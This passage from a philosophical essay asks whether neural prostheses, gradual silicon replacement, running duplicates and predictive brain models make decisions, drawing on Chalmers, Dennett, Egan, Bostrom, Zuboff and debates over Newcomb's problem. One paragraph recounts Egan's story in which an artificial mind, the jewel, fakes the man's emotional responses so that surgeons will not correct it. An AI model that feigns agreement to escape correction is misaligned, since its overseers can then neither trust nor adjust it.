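The scrambled pulses show that the benefit came from the pattern and not just the electricity. They also show that the device could spoil a choice, so it was not idle like the spare copy in Maudlin's Olympia. They don't show that the right pattern contained the answer, since static can ruin a phone call without carrying any information about the conversation. The effect also seems to depend on where the pulses go. Discover's *Augmenting Memory With A Neuroprosthesis* reports that scrambled stimulation of monkeys' hippocampus did no harm, but random stimulation lowered the scores of all five patients Roeder's team tried it on.

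If a chip in Ana's head sent out the wrong pattern and she refused the job, it isn't obvious that the refusal would be hers. Her neurons also fire at random sometimes, and we still attribute the result to her, so an occasional chip error of the same size seems no different. But if the fault made her refuse every offer, however high the salary, she would no longer be weighing the pay. If someone else controlled the fault to make her refuse, that person would have decided for her.

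### Replacing the brain piece by piece

These devices assist living neurons. Deadwyler told IOP Publishing that if disease had damaged a larger area, a future system could record the signals entering that area and send the appropriate outputs to the regions that normally receive them. Several thinkers have imagined replacing more and more of the brain in this way until no neurons are left.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed one version in 1980, in a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who denied that a computer could understand anything merely by running the right program. Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells with chips, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. The person would keep talking exactly as before. Pylyshyn argued that if Searle was right, the person would at some point stop meaning anything by the words, a conclusion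 Pylyshyn found hard to take seriously.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a more elaborate operation in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of an awake patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient has a button that switches between the tissue and the program, and the surgeon adjusts the program until pressing the button makes no noticeable difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer, until the skull is empty.

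The button protects the patient less than it seems to. If the program sends the same signals to the rest of the brain as the tissue did, the patient will say that nothing has changed, even if their experience is different.

### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses gradual replacement to argue that a system's functional organisation fully determines its conscious experience. Functional organisation here is close to what he elsewhere calls causal topology. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. His fading qualia argument, with Ana as the patient, goes as follows:

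1. Suppose that a silicon system with exactly Ana's functional organisation would have no experience at all.
2. Surgeons could turn Ana into that system by replacing one neuron at a time, without changing her organisation.
3. Her experience would then either vanish suddenly, when they replaced some single neuron, or fade over many steps.
4. It is implausible that one neuron could make the difference between full experience and none.
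5. If her experience faded, there would be a stage at which she saw only a faint pink but sincerely judged that she saw bright red, since her organisation would still produce the same judgements.
6. It is implausible that someone rational and attentive, with nothing malfunctioning, could be so wrong about her own experience.
7. So the silicon system would probably have experience.

This leaves open whether the silicon system's experience would be like Ana's. The dancing qualia argument addresses that:

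1. Suppose that the silicon system would see blue where Ana sees red.
2. Somewhere in the series of replacements, two stages must differ noticeably in experience although they differ in only a small part of the brain.
3. At one of those stages, surgeons could install both versions of that part, neural and silicon, with a switch between them.
4. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour she experienced each time.
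5. Her organisation would stay the same, so she would notice nothing.
6. It is implausible that such vivid changes could occur in front of her without her noticing.
7. So the silicon system's experience would probably be the same as hers.

Chalmers finds fading and dancing qualia very implausible, but he doesn't claim to derive a contradiction. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) objects that if the signal reaching the front of the brain stays exactly the same, it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change in experience. I think the fading argument has a similar weakness.

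A sceptic who doubts the all-silicon Ana when she says she sees red has little reason to believe the half-silicon Ana, since both would be equally sincere and attentive. The arguments make it harder to deny that silicon could be conscious, but they don't prove that it could be.

### What replacement does to a decision

Both arguments assume that behaviour stays the same throughout. Ana accepts the job whether surgeons have replaced none, half or all of her neurons, so her acceptance is no evidence that she is still deciding. The arguments also assume that her internal organisation stays the same, and this is the assumption that matters. If the pay still outweighs the distance, and news of her sister's illness would still have stopped her, then she is still deciding, whether or not her qualia fade. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings decide anything would need Chalmers's arguments,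 or something like them, to reach that conclusion.

Replacing parts of a brain with chips preserves the brain's organisation only down to the size of the parts replaced. A chip that replaces one neuron could contain a lookup table, but the table would be only a small part of how Ana weighs the offer. If a single chip replaced everything between hearing the offer and answering it, a lookup table could give all the same answers without any weighing. Replacing single cells, as Pylyshyn describes, is therefore more likely to preserve the weighing than replacing whole layers, as Moravec describes, unless Moravec's programs also reproduce how the neurons within each layer affect one another.

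Sharing a decision is much less mysterious than half having an experience. Ana's sister could help so much with Ana's reply that the decision became partly the sister's. In gradual replacement, though, nobody else takes over what Ana gives up, because the chips have no views of their own about the job. If silicon couldn't decide, the employer would eventually receive an acceptance that rested on all of Ana's reasons but nobody had decided to send. There is also only one Ana throughout, so her case doesn't raise the question of whose choice counts, as a complete duplicate beside her brain would.

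### Searle's reply

Searle answered the replacement argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He allowed that the chips might preserve the patient's mind, but thought this was not guaranteed. In one of his scenarios, the patient is going blind and wants to say so, but hears their own voice say, outside their control, that they see a red object. Their awareness shrinks to nothing while their body carries on as usual. Similarly, Ana might want to refuse the job but hear herself accept it, in which case she would behave as usual without having made the decision.

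The difficulty is where her wish to refuse would occur. If it occurred in her remaining neurons, they would have to fire differently from before. But the chips send them the same signals as the old cells did, so their firing would not change. If it occurred in the chips, their organisation would have changed, which the thought experiment rules out. Searle's scenario requires either chips that don't work as described or a mind whose thoughts make no difference to anything in the brain.

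This difficulty doesn't arise in a milder version, where the patient's awareness fades without her noticing. Searle is right that identical behaviour doesn't logically guarantee experience, but in this version Ana has no thwarted wish to refuse, and her reasons still determine what she does. She would be somewhat like the sleeping parents who wake when their baby cries, though her unconscious process would be far more elaborate.

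### Neurons without a neat boundary

Another objection is that a real neuron may have no short list of inputs and outputs for a chip to copy. Neurons release neuropeptides, pass current through gap junctions, and grow and lose synapses. The fly model left out the first two. A chip that did everything a neuron does would have to absorb and release the same chemicals and grow new connections, so it might effectively be a neuron.

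Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature that sharply restrict which materials can have the right organisation. The principle could then be true even if no silicon system ever had that organisation. This is a serious objection to using gradual replacement to predict what surgeons could do. It is a weaker objection to the conditional claim that chips would preserve the decision if they did preserve the organisation.

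The monkeys' prosthesis suggests that a replacement part doesn't always have to be exact. It recorded a tiny fraction of the prefrontal neurons, and its pulses activated whole groups of cells at once, yet the monkeys chose better with it. But the task was simple and the living neurons around the electrodes did most of the processing, so crude parts might not be good enough for a whole brain. Such parts might also fail only gradually. If a chip responded just as Ana's neurons do this week but couldn't form new connections, she might make the same decision on Thursday but a different one about the next job, because she would have learned less from this one.

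## A duplicate that runs in step with the brain

If surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time, there is only one Ana at every stage. Suppose engineers instead leave her brain intact and connect the silicon model to her senses and her hand. Two complete systems then work on the job offer at once, and either could sign the letter. Two well-known stories describe a similar arrangement.

### Hubert and Yorick

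In *Where Am I?*, Dennett (1978) tells a story as if it had happened to him. Surgeons move his brain, which he names Yorick, into a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. Technicians also write a computer program called Hubert, which copies the brain's information processing and runs at the same speed. Both receive every signal from the body's senses, but only Yorick's outputs reach the muscles. The technicians compare the two sets of outputs for weeks and find no difference. Dennett remarks that this doesn't prove Hubert has the brain's functional structure. He is right, because an ideal lookup table would have produced the same outputs.

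A switch can give control of the body to either Yorick, the brain, or Hubert, the program. When Dennett flips it mid-sentence, Hubert finishes Yorick's sentence without a pause. Dennett leaves the switch's two positions unmarked and flips it every few months. One day he flips it in front of an audience, and someone else begins to speak with his mouth. Two weeks earlier, the brain and the program had fallen slightly out of step, and the difference grew as each responded a little differently to the next input. The new speaker has spent those two weeks hearing his own voice "say things I didn't mean to say", and he doesn't know whether he is Hubert or Yorick.

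### The jewel and its teacher

*Learning to Be Me* (Egan 1995, first published in 1990) is a story set in a world where almost everyone has a small computer, called the jewel, in their skull. The jewel receives the same sensory signals as the brain but can't move the body. Another device, the teacher, monitors a sample of the brain's neurons. Whenever the jewel's thoughts differ from the brain's, the teacher alters the jewel until they match. Most people "switch" by their early thirties. Surgeons turn off the teacher and give the jewel control of the body. A computer then compares the outputs of jewel and brain for a week, after which the surgeons throw the brain away.

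Two months before his own operation, the narrator decides to order some apples and watches his hand move on to the next item in the catalogue. He first assumes that the jewel has seized his body, then realises that it couldn't have done so without surgery, and that he is the jewel. He never controlled the body. The teacher had kept changing his intentions to match its movements, and now the teacher has failed.

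### One decision, two, or a decision and a shadow

Suppose Ana has Dennett's arrangement, with her brain connected to her hand and the model as the spare. On Thursday evening both decide to accept, and she signs.

At fourteen, Egan's narrator would have counted one decision. He thought that as long as the brain and the jewel agreed, there was only one person, who had a spare just as people have two kidneys. On this shared-decision view, the brain and the model both realise Ana's one decision. On the two-decision view, each makes a separate decision of the same type. On the shadow view, the brain alone decides, because only its output moves the pen.

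If someone throws the switch just before Ana signs, the signature will be the same. All three views predict this, but it raises a problem for the shadow view. The switch changes only which system's output reaches the hand, not how the model has weighed the offer. If the model hadn't already decided, a change in the wiring to the hand would have to turn its earlier activity into a decision. Similarly, Hubert could finish Dennett's sentence only because he was already set to say the rest of it. The shadow view is right that the brain decided what Ana signed. But a decision doesn't need to move anything. If the implant that carries commands to Ana's hand failed after she made up her mind, she would still have decided.

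Suppose engineers cut the model's link to Ana's senses on Wednesday but leave the model running. It can keep weighing what it has already learned and may reach an answer on Thursday, though without hearing her sister's last phone call. Ana's deliberation continues as before. The shared-decision view can describe this as the loss of a spare, but unlike a removed kidney, the disconnected model can keep deliberating. Dennett expects that a spare of his own brain, left running without input, would be a second Dennett with no body.

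A single disagreement is even harder for the shared-decision view to explain. If Ana accepts and the model refuses, they can't have made the same decision. A defender could reply that one decision process became two when they disagreed. But no connection between Ana and the model broke at that moment, so it's hard to see what could have split the process. Egan's jewel considers both descriptions of itself. On one, the teacher has been murdering it every microsecond for twenty-eight years, and on the other, it has existed only for the seven weeks since the teacher failed.

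A spare that disagrees with the brain also explains how Searle's patient could have a thwarted wish, since the spare gives the wish a place to occur that a single brain lacked.

### How the wiring settles the count

Agreement alone can't settle how many decisions there are, but the A-B-D circuit shows how wiring can. Suppose the circuit has two memory cells, D1 and D2, which both receive the reason A and the veto B. An engineer can connect them in several ways:

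- **Separate**: each cell applies the circuit's rule to its own present value.
- **Following**: D1 uses its own value, and D2 uses D1's value instead of its own.
- **Cross-checked**: each cell applies the rule as if it were on whenever either cell is on.

In the undisturbed run, both cells turn on at step 1 and stay on in all three wirings. A veto turns both off. The clamp test, applied to one cell at a time, distinguishes the wirings.

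| Wiring | After forcing D1 to 0 | After forcing D2 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | D1 stays off, D2 stays on | D2 stays off, D1 stays on |
| Following | Both end up off | D2 comes back on, D1 stays on |
| Cross-checked | D1 comes back on, D2 stays on | D2 comes back on, D1 stays on |

The cross-checked pair fits the shared-decision view because the two cells store one decision with a backup. The separate cells hold two decisions that happen to agree, and Hubert and Yorick are like them. Egan's jewel is closer to the following cell while the teacher works.

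Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, reaches a similar test for conscious experience. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Drawing an imaginary plane along the length of every wire changes nothing, but sliding a sheet of insulation into that plane creates two computers. Moving them apart afterwards makes no further difference. The insulation blocks no current, because none was crossing the plane, but it changes what would happen in other circumstances. Without it, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half instead. Once it is in place, the two halves would behave differently if they received different inputs. By this test, Ana's brain and her model have been two systems since Monday.

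Bostrom defines "Duplication" as the thesis that two brains in identical states have two experiences, and "Unification" as the thesis that they share one. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any new pain, a conclusion Bostrom thinks we should reject. Bruno (2008), in a mailing-list discussion of the paper, called this reasoning "wishful thinking". Unwelcome consequences seem a weak reason to believe that there are two experiences. The case for counting two decisions rests instead on what would happen if someone disturbed one system and left the other alone.

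The number of independent systems can differ from the number of machines. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a language model's operations often run across several chips, and that successive inputs go to different servers, so no single piece of hardware corresponds to one conversation. Ana's model could likewise run on a thousand processors and still make only one decision.

### Partial duplicates

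Bostrom also asks what happens partway between one mind and two. In one version, engineers duplicate every component of the computer but merge each pair's outputs before they reach the next pair. This doubles only single operations, which are much too simple to support an experience. If the engineers let the duplicates run through longer stretches of computation before merging their outputs, some stretches will eventually be large enough, and separate for long enough, to support part of a second experience. Each part is a full duplicate of the corresponding part of the original experience.

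A decision could also be duplicated in part. For an hour on Wednesday, engineers might duplicate only the part of Ana's model that weighs the distance from her family, and then merge the results. Some of the work would be repeated, but the model would reach only one conclusion, so it seems best to count this as one decision.

In the other version, the engineers put a leaky insulator everywhere at once, and at each point a signal crosses with some probability, so the two halves are neither fully joined nor fully separate. Bostrom finds the same difficulty in a single computer with unreliable parts. If each logic gate follows its rule 99% of the time, the chance that 100 gate operations all go right is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. A run without errors surely counts as carrying out the program if the gates are nearly perfect, but it is only a coincidence if the gates' outputs don't depend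 on their inputs. Any sharp cut-off between these cases would be arbitrary.

Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience can be fractional, such as 0.85 of a mind, even though the experience feels no different. If so, Chalmers's patient could gradually lose experience as neurons were replaced, without misjudging how anything looked.

As the gates become less reliable, pay and distance have less effect on which answer the computer gives. We can describe this by saying that the computer weighs the offer badly, so we don't seem to need to say that it makes 0.85 of a decision.

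### Zuboff's scattered brain

Bostrom's insulated halves are both complete computers, but *The Story of a Brain* (Zuboff, 1981) imagines separating incomplete parts. In the story, scientists keep a friend's brain in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by making his neurons fire in the right patterns. A drunken watchman splits the brain in two. Signals sent between the halves by wire or radio would arrive too late, so the scientists attach a programmed cartridge to each half to supply the impulses that the other half would have sent. The halves no longer affect each other, so the scientists can put them in different laboratories and run them on different days. Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant.

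A character named Cassander keeps asking whether the scientists have removed something essential, such as the causal connection between the parts. The others always answer that the change makes no difference to any neuron. Eventually an attendant realizes that if connection, position and timing don't matter, one neuron of each type firing once would be enough for every experience anyone could have, and that such neurons are already firing in everybody's head. His own experiences, including the ones that taught him about neurons, might then exist only as scattered firings of this kind, so the theory undermines its own evidence.

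Cassander's worry about causal connection is justified for decisions, whether or not it is for experience. Suppose one half of Ana's brain represents the pay and the other represents her family, and a cartridge feeds each half a prepared copy of the other's signals. If the employer cuts the salary on Wednesday, the family half will keep receiving the signals for the old salary. Every neuron might fire exactly as in an ordinary week, but neither consideration could outweigh the other, because neither affects the other. Zuboff's cartridges therefore eliminate the decision process, unlike Bostrom's insulation, which turns one process into two.

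Zuboff also argued elsewhere for Unification. According to Bostrom, he imagined surgeons swapping matching parts between two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table until all the material had changed places. If you are one of these brains, Zuboff reasoned, you end up at the other end without having moved there at any particular step, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved. There are likewise two sets of decisions, because there is always a whole brain at each end, and disturbing one wouldn't affect the other.

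### Agreement that depends on correction

Hubert stays in step with Yorick unaided, but Egan's jewel does so because the teacher keeps correcting it. The jewel's agreement with the brain is therefore much weaker evidence that it works as the brain does. Even a memory cell with no rule of its own would match D at every step if a teacher kept resetting it to D's value. If the teacher were turned off, the cell would keep its last value, and a veto would no longer affect it.

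Correction also affects whether the jewel's decision is its own. Suppose Ana has a jewel, and on Wednesday it begins to favour refusing because it gives more weight to the distance than her brain does. The teacher changes the weight, and on Thursday the jewel decides to accept. The jewel may have weighed pay against distance, but the teacher adjusted the balance to match her brain's decision, and would have made the jewel refuse if her brain had refused.

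Past correction is less of a problem. Parents correct their children for years, and the children still grow up to make their own decisions. If engineers train Ana's model by correcting its errors and then leave it alone from Monday, its answer on Thursday comes from its own weighing. The same seems true if the teacher stays on all week but never has to correct anything, like the idle spare copy in Maudlin's Olympia.

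Turning off the teacher for a week, as Egan's surgeons do, is therefore a sensible test, but his narrator comes to doubt how well they run it. The jewel doesn't age as neurons do, so the two must eventually diverge, and he suspects that the hospital keeps the test short for this reason. His own jewel fails to match his brain, yet the surgeons remove the brain anyway. He guesses that they erase the record of any mismatch, in which case the test can't show how reliable jewels are.

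Weeks of identical outputs should also make us suspicious, because the brain is noisy and such agreement might mean that something is synchronizing it with the model. Shared inputs could synchronize them slightly. When Ana says "I'll take it", the model also receives the sound of her voice, which might tip it toward the same choice if it hasn't yet settled on one.

The jewel can also match the man's choices by pretending. After the teacher fails, the man falls in love with a woman called Cathy. The jewel feels nothing for her but tries to react as he would, because it expects the surgeons to correct it if they notice a difference. If both then decide to kiss her, he does so out of love and the jewel out of fear, so it is hardly the same decision.

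### Which of them is Ana

Whether the brain or the model controls the hand determines whose decision produces the signature. Theories of personal identity differ on whether the model is Ana, and control of the hand doesn't settle that question.

On a bodily theory, a person continues where her living body or brain continues. The model is then someone else with Ana's memories, so its decision is not hers. On a psychological theory, such as Derek Parfit's, what matters is continuity of memories, beliefs, desires and character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses a patient who changes doctors. Reading the clinical notes doesn't make the new doctor psychologically continuous with the old one, but being a functional duplicate with identical memories presumably would. Ana's model starts from the state of her brain on Monday, so it would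 pass this test, while a program that had only read her diary would not.

The psychological theory has a difficulty here because by Thursday two deciders are continuous with Monday's Ana, and they can't both be her if they are different people. Kent (2019) recounts in *Replication Ethics* that Parfit considered a person who divides into two and concluded that the original is neither of them. He thought division was still about as good as ordinary survival, because each successor has what matters, and having two successors is not the same as having none.

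Neither successor in Parfit's example is the undisturbed original, but Ana's brain has never left her head, which may seem to give it the better claim. Dennett finds such a claim "a bit legalistic". He observes that if Hubert had been running the body for years while Yorick sat idle, Hubert could claim squatter's rights.

Under branching theories, Ana and the model can both be continuations of Monday's Ana, but that doesn't make either a continuation of the other. If Ana promised her sister on Monday to call before accepting any job, perhaps both should keep that promise. But if only Ana signs on Thursday, the model hasn't promised the employer anything. So even under these theories, the model can't make Thursday's choice for her.

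People who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival disagree about this too. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of them in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that emulation would be real revival, with their experience continuing, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not. In a separate survey of philosophers that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1% thought that stepping into a teletransporter would be death and 35.2% thought it would be survival.

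People who accept emulation as survival disagree about copies. Some hold that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting one would kill someone. Others think a person consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch might be permissible as long as the memories survive elsewhere. The survey question was about revival after preservation, when the original would no longer be alive to object, so even a yes doesn't imply that a model could speak for Ana while she is alive.

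Asking the model whether it is Ana wouldn't settle the question. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic too, and that a sceptic's emulation would probably be distressed to learn what it was. If Ana thinks a copy would be her, her model will say that it is Ana, whether or not she is right.

Kent is less sure than Parfit that the matter is closed. He suggests that before anyone knew about DNA, people might reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about. A future science of consciousness might likewise give a reason to identify a person with only one of two identical successors, though Kent doesn't claim that it will.

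### Running the same week a thousand times

If running Ana's model makes a decision, engineers could make a thousand decisions by running it a thousand times. Kent considers the value of such repetition with an example in which technicians can emulate either the rest of a dying woman's life *N* times or the lives of *N* different dying people once each. Each emulation runs in isolation, and the repeated runs are exactly alike. He calls the view that the repeats add nothing "replication futility", and the view that they add less than different lives would "replication inferiority". He doesn't settle on either, but finds it hard to escape the intuition that it is less good to create a billion identical lives than a billion different ones.

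Kent also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between one run and several, since we could regard each wire in a single computer as two thinner wires side by side. Bostrom's insulation at least partly answers this, because an imaginary division doesn't let the two halves respond separately. By his test, a thousand isolated runs of Ana's week would contain a thousand decisions. But if the runs are exactly alike, she would learn nothing from the last 999 that she couldn't have learned from the first, so a thousand acceptances would give her no more reason to take the job than one.

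Kent argues that tiny glitches, such as a briefly altered shade of colour, would hardly change the value of a repeated life. They could matter much more to a close decision. If the engineers gave every run its own random noise, about 700 runs might accept and 300 refuse. Ana could learn from this how divided she is, but if she refused, the 700 acceptances wouldn't override her decision.

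## The predictor in Newcomb's problem

The runs of Ana's model can't override her decision, but they may affect which decision is rational for her. Decision theorists, who study which choices are rational, have long argued about a case of this kind. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

Ana sees a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. She can take only the closed box or take both. Earlier, a predictor predicted her choice. If it predicted that she would take only the closed box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise, it left that box empty. Ana knows all this, and she knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

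She could treat each option as evidence about what is in the closed box:

closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory recommends the option with the higher expected payoff, so according to the theory Ana should leave the $1,000 and take only the closed box. With these sums, the recommendation is the same for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

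Causal decision theory counts only what Ana's choice would cause. The predictor has already acted, so she can't change what is in the closed box. If it holds $1,000,000, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) imagines that the closed box has no back, so that a friend can see inside. Whatever the friend sees, the friend knows that Ana would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

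Nozick found that people divide almost evenly, and that many on each side think the other side is just being silly. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, argue that the two sides are describing different games. Let *y* be Ana's choice and *g* the predictor's guess. We can write their joint probability in two ways:

*P*(*y*, *g*) = *P*(*g* | *y*) *P*(*y*) = *P*(*y* | *g*) *P*(*g*).

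People who would take only the closed box assume that Ana sets the probability of her choice, *P*(*y*), while the predictor sets how its guess depends on that choice. People who would take both boxes assume that the predictor sets the probability of its guess, *P*(*g*), while Ana chooses with whatever odds she likes, regardless of the guess. Wolpert and Benford prove that these two sets of assumptions can't both hold. For example, if Ana takes both boxes three times in four whatever the guess, no predictor can always be right.

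This explains why each argument looks sound, but not which game Ana is playing. That seems to depend on how the guess comes to match her choice. The predictor could, for example, run a model of her brain.

### A copy inside the predictor

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson argues that a good enough predictor must contain a copy of the person. Ana could base her choice on anything she remembers. Aaronson imagines someone who remembers an irritating counsellor at summer camp, counts the letters in a few words from the memory, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict that choice, the predictor would have to reproduce the memory and the train of thought. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it reliably could also predict everything else about you.

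Aaronson counts a perfect predictor of a person as a second copy of that person. On this view, Ana, standing in front of the boxes, can't know whether she is the woman or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so she can have a reason to leave the $1,000 even though she can't change the past.

A lookup table could predict Ana's choice without being a copy of her. But Aaronson's argument still works if the predictor runs something organised like her brain and she can't tell which of the two she is.

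He also shows that tossing a coin wouldn't help her. If she leaves the open box with probability *p*, a predictor that knows *p* can fill the closed box with the same probability. Her expected winnings are then

$1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is 1. The predictor needs only her odds, not the particular random events in her brain, though if people are as unpredictable as Aaronson elsewhere speculates, even the odds may be out of reach.

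### One computation in two places

Yudkowsky reaches the same choice without asking Ana to wonder whether she is the simulation. He starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose you have inspected both machines completely, and someone trustworthy has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You give each answer a 50% chance. You are sure that the two displays will agree, whereas independent displays would have a 50% chance of differing. You would know what the Neptune display shows as soon as you saw the Mongolian one, even though no signal had passed between them and you already knew everything about their physical state.

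You didn't know the result of the sum, so Yudkowsky adds that result to the causal diagram, with arrows to both displays. The added node represents your uncertainty, which behaves as though the two displays had a common cause. He doesn't claim that the abstract sum physically moves the displays.

Yudkowsky then describes Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy Andy at seven in the morning and run the copy in identical surroundings. Both hear a recording say that the experimenters have already filled the closed box or left it empty. The experimenters base its contents on the copy's choice, and Andy chooses at eight. Yudkowsky replaces the random noise in Andy's mind with numbers from a repeatable formula, so the two can't differ unless the hardware fails. In his view, supposing that Andy chooses differently while holding the copy's choice fixed is like imagining that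 678 × 987 has one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

Timeless decision theory tells you to choose as though you controlled the output of the computation you implement, wherever it runs. Yudkowsky's online post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives a formula. For each possible output *a*, add up

*U*(*o*) × *P*(if this computation yielded *a*, the outcome would be *o*)

over all outcomes *o*, where *U*(*o*) is the value of an outcome to you, and choose the *a* with the highest total. If Andy's computation yielded "closed box only", the copy would leave the open box, the experimenters would fill the closed one, and Andy would get $1,000,000. If it yielded "both", he would get $1,000.

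The theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, people who chew gum are far more likely to die of throat abscesses, but only because one gene causes both the abscesses and the habit. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the risk in both groups, but deciding to chew is evidence that you have the gene. Evidential decision theory therefore seems to recommend giving up gum, though some of its defenders deny this. Timeless decision theory recommends chewing, as causal decision theory does, because the gene doesn't run a copy of your deliberation.

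*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) developed the idea into a theory that tells you to think of yourself as settling what a fixed mathematical function returns, and to pick whichever result would turn out best if the function returned it everywhere. A peer-reviewed version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), uses the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between two systems that implement the same function. If we suppose that one had given a different output, we have to suppose the same of the other.

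No model of a living brain would match it as exactly as Andy's copy matches Andy. Gary Drescher, who had discussed similar problems in his book *Good and Real*, allows for this in his comments on Yudkowsky's work. In his version, Ana asks what would follow from the output of the computation she approximately implements, wherever a physical system approximately implements it. She can also think of herself as one physical person asking what else would be true if she chose a certain way, rather than as an abstract computation with several physical instances, as Yudkowsky's wording suggests. She can do that without believing that she and the model are the same person.

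### Not knowing which one you are

Aaronson's argument also works within ordinary causal decision theory. Suppose Ana thinks it equally likely that she is the original or the model, and cares only about how much money the original gets. If she is the model, leaving the open box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the closed one. If she is the original, taking the open box as well adds $1,000. The expected causal gains are

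leaving the open box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

taking both boxes: 0.5 × $1,000 = $500.

Leaving the open box has the higher expected payoff as long as Ana thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,001 chance that she is the model. The calculation requires only that the predictor act on the model's choice, so it doesn't use the predictor's 99% accuracy.

The argument requires the model to have experiences and to have the same evidence as Ana. If the model had no experiences, Ana could infer from her own that she was the original. If the predictor told only the original that she was the original, she would no longer have a causal reason to leave the $1,000.

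The assumption about money may fail if Ana is selfish. Aaronson makes it explicit when a reader objects that someone inside a simulation can't rely on the boxes to behave like real ones. He replies that even the simulated person's goal is, by assumption, to maximise what the real one earns. But a faithful model of a selfish Ana might care about itself instead of her, and it will never spend any money. Such a model gains nothing from either choice, so the only remaining consideration is the $500 in favour of taking both boxes. Perhaps a model that believed it was probably Ana would still act for her benefit, but the argument has to assume this.

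### Does Ana's choice control the model's?

The most natural objection to timeless and functional decision theory is that the model made its choice this morning and Ana makes hers tonight. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz presses this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), using a version of the problem in which the closed box is transparent. Suppose Ana can see that the box is empty. In ordinary English, we would say that if she took that box alone, she would get an empty box. She has no control over its contents, however well the predictor has done in the past.

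Yudkowsky replies that this answer describes an impossible world, in which one computation gives two results. That is a good reply for Andy and his copy, which are deterministic and exactly alike. It is weaker for Ana, whose brain is noisy and whose model is only approximate. A mismatch between her brain and the model would be unlikely but not contradictory.

The reply also creates a new difficulty. If Ana's decision function yields "both", then asking what would happen if it yielded "closed box only" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that mathematicians let anything follow from such a supposition, so the closed box would be both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of how to reason from these suppositions, and treat finding one as an open problem. Schwarz asks why they don't use a more ordinary supposition, such as "I am the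 kind of agent who leaves the open box". Ana could entertain that without supposing anything mathematically false, and it seems to be enough, since the prediction depends on what kind of agent she is.

Drescher is sympathetic to the new theories but worries that they assume their answer. The dispute is about whether Ana may infer "if I took both, the model would have taken both", and the theories build in that inference when they represent her choice and the model's by a single item in the diagram. Drescher gives an alternative description in which the predictor's copy of the procedure is a separate, fixed item, which recommends taking both boxes. He thinks this description is wrong but says that someone still has to explain why.

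### Predictors that simulate nobody

A predictor may not need a model of Ana. Several of Aaronson's readers made this point, and one observed that if his argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. Aaronson answers that the predictor must at least reproduce whatever the choice depends on, so the copy may exist only for the moment of choosing. This is a large concession, because many people's choices may depend on very little.

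In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) uses this point as an objection to the theory. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor only looks up where people come from. The predictor then runs nothing like their deliberation, so functional decision theory, on its most natural reading, recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting a choice are of this kind, so the theory would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

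| How the predictor works | Evidential | Causal, sure of being the original | Causal, allowing for being the model | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a model with Ana's point of view | Closed only | Both | Closed only | Closed only |
| Runs a model with no point of view | Closed only | Both | Both | Closed only |
| Uses a correlate Ana doesn't know about | Closed only | Both | Both | Both |

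The words "doesn't know about" in the last row matter because, if Ana knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor looked at nothing else, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the closed box. In that case, even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes.

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, suggested that defenders of functional decision theory could accept taking both boxes in these cases. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. He is right that the money is equally appealing whatever the method, but someone who thinks the model's choice matters because the model weighs Ana's reasons should expect the method to matter. Peixoto's decoder predicted monkeys' choices without weighing any reasons, and a list of nationalities is even further from weighing them.

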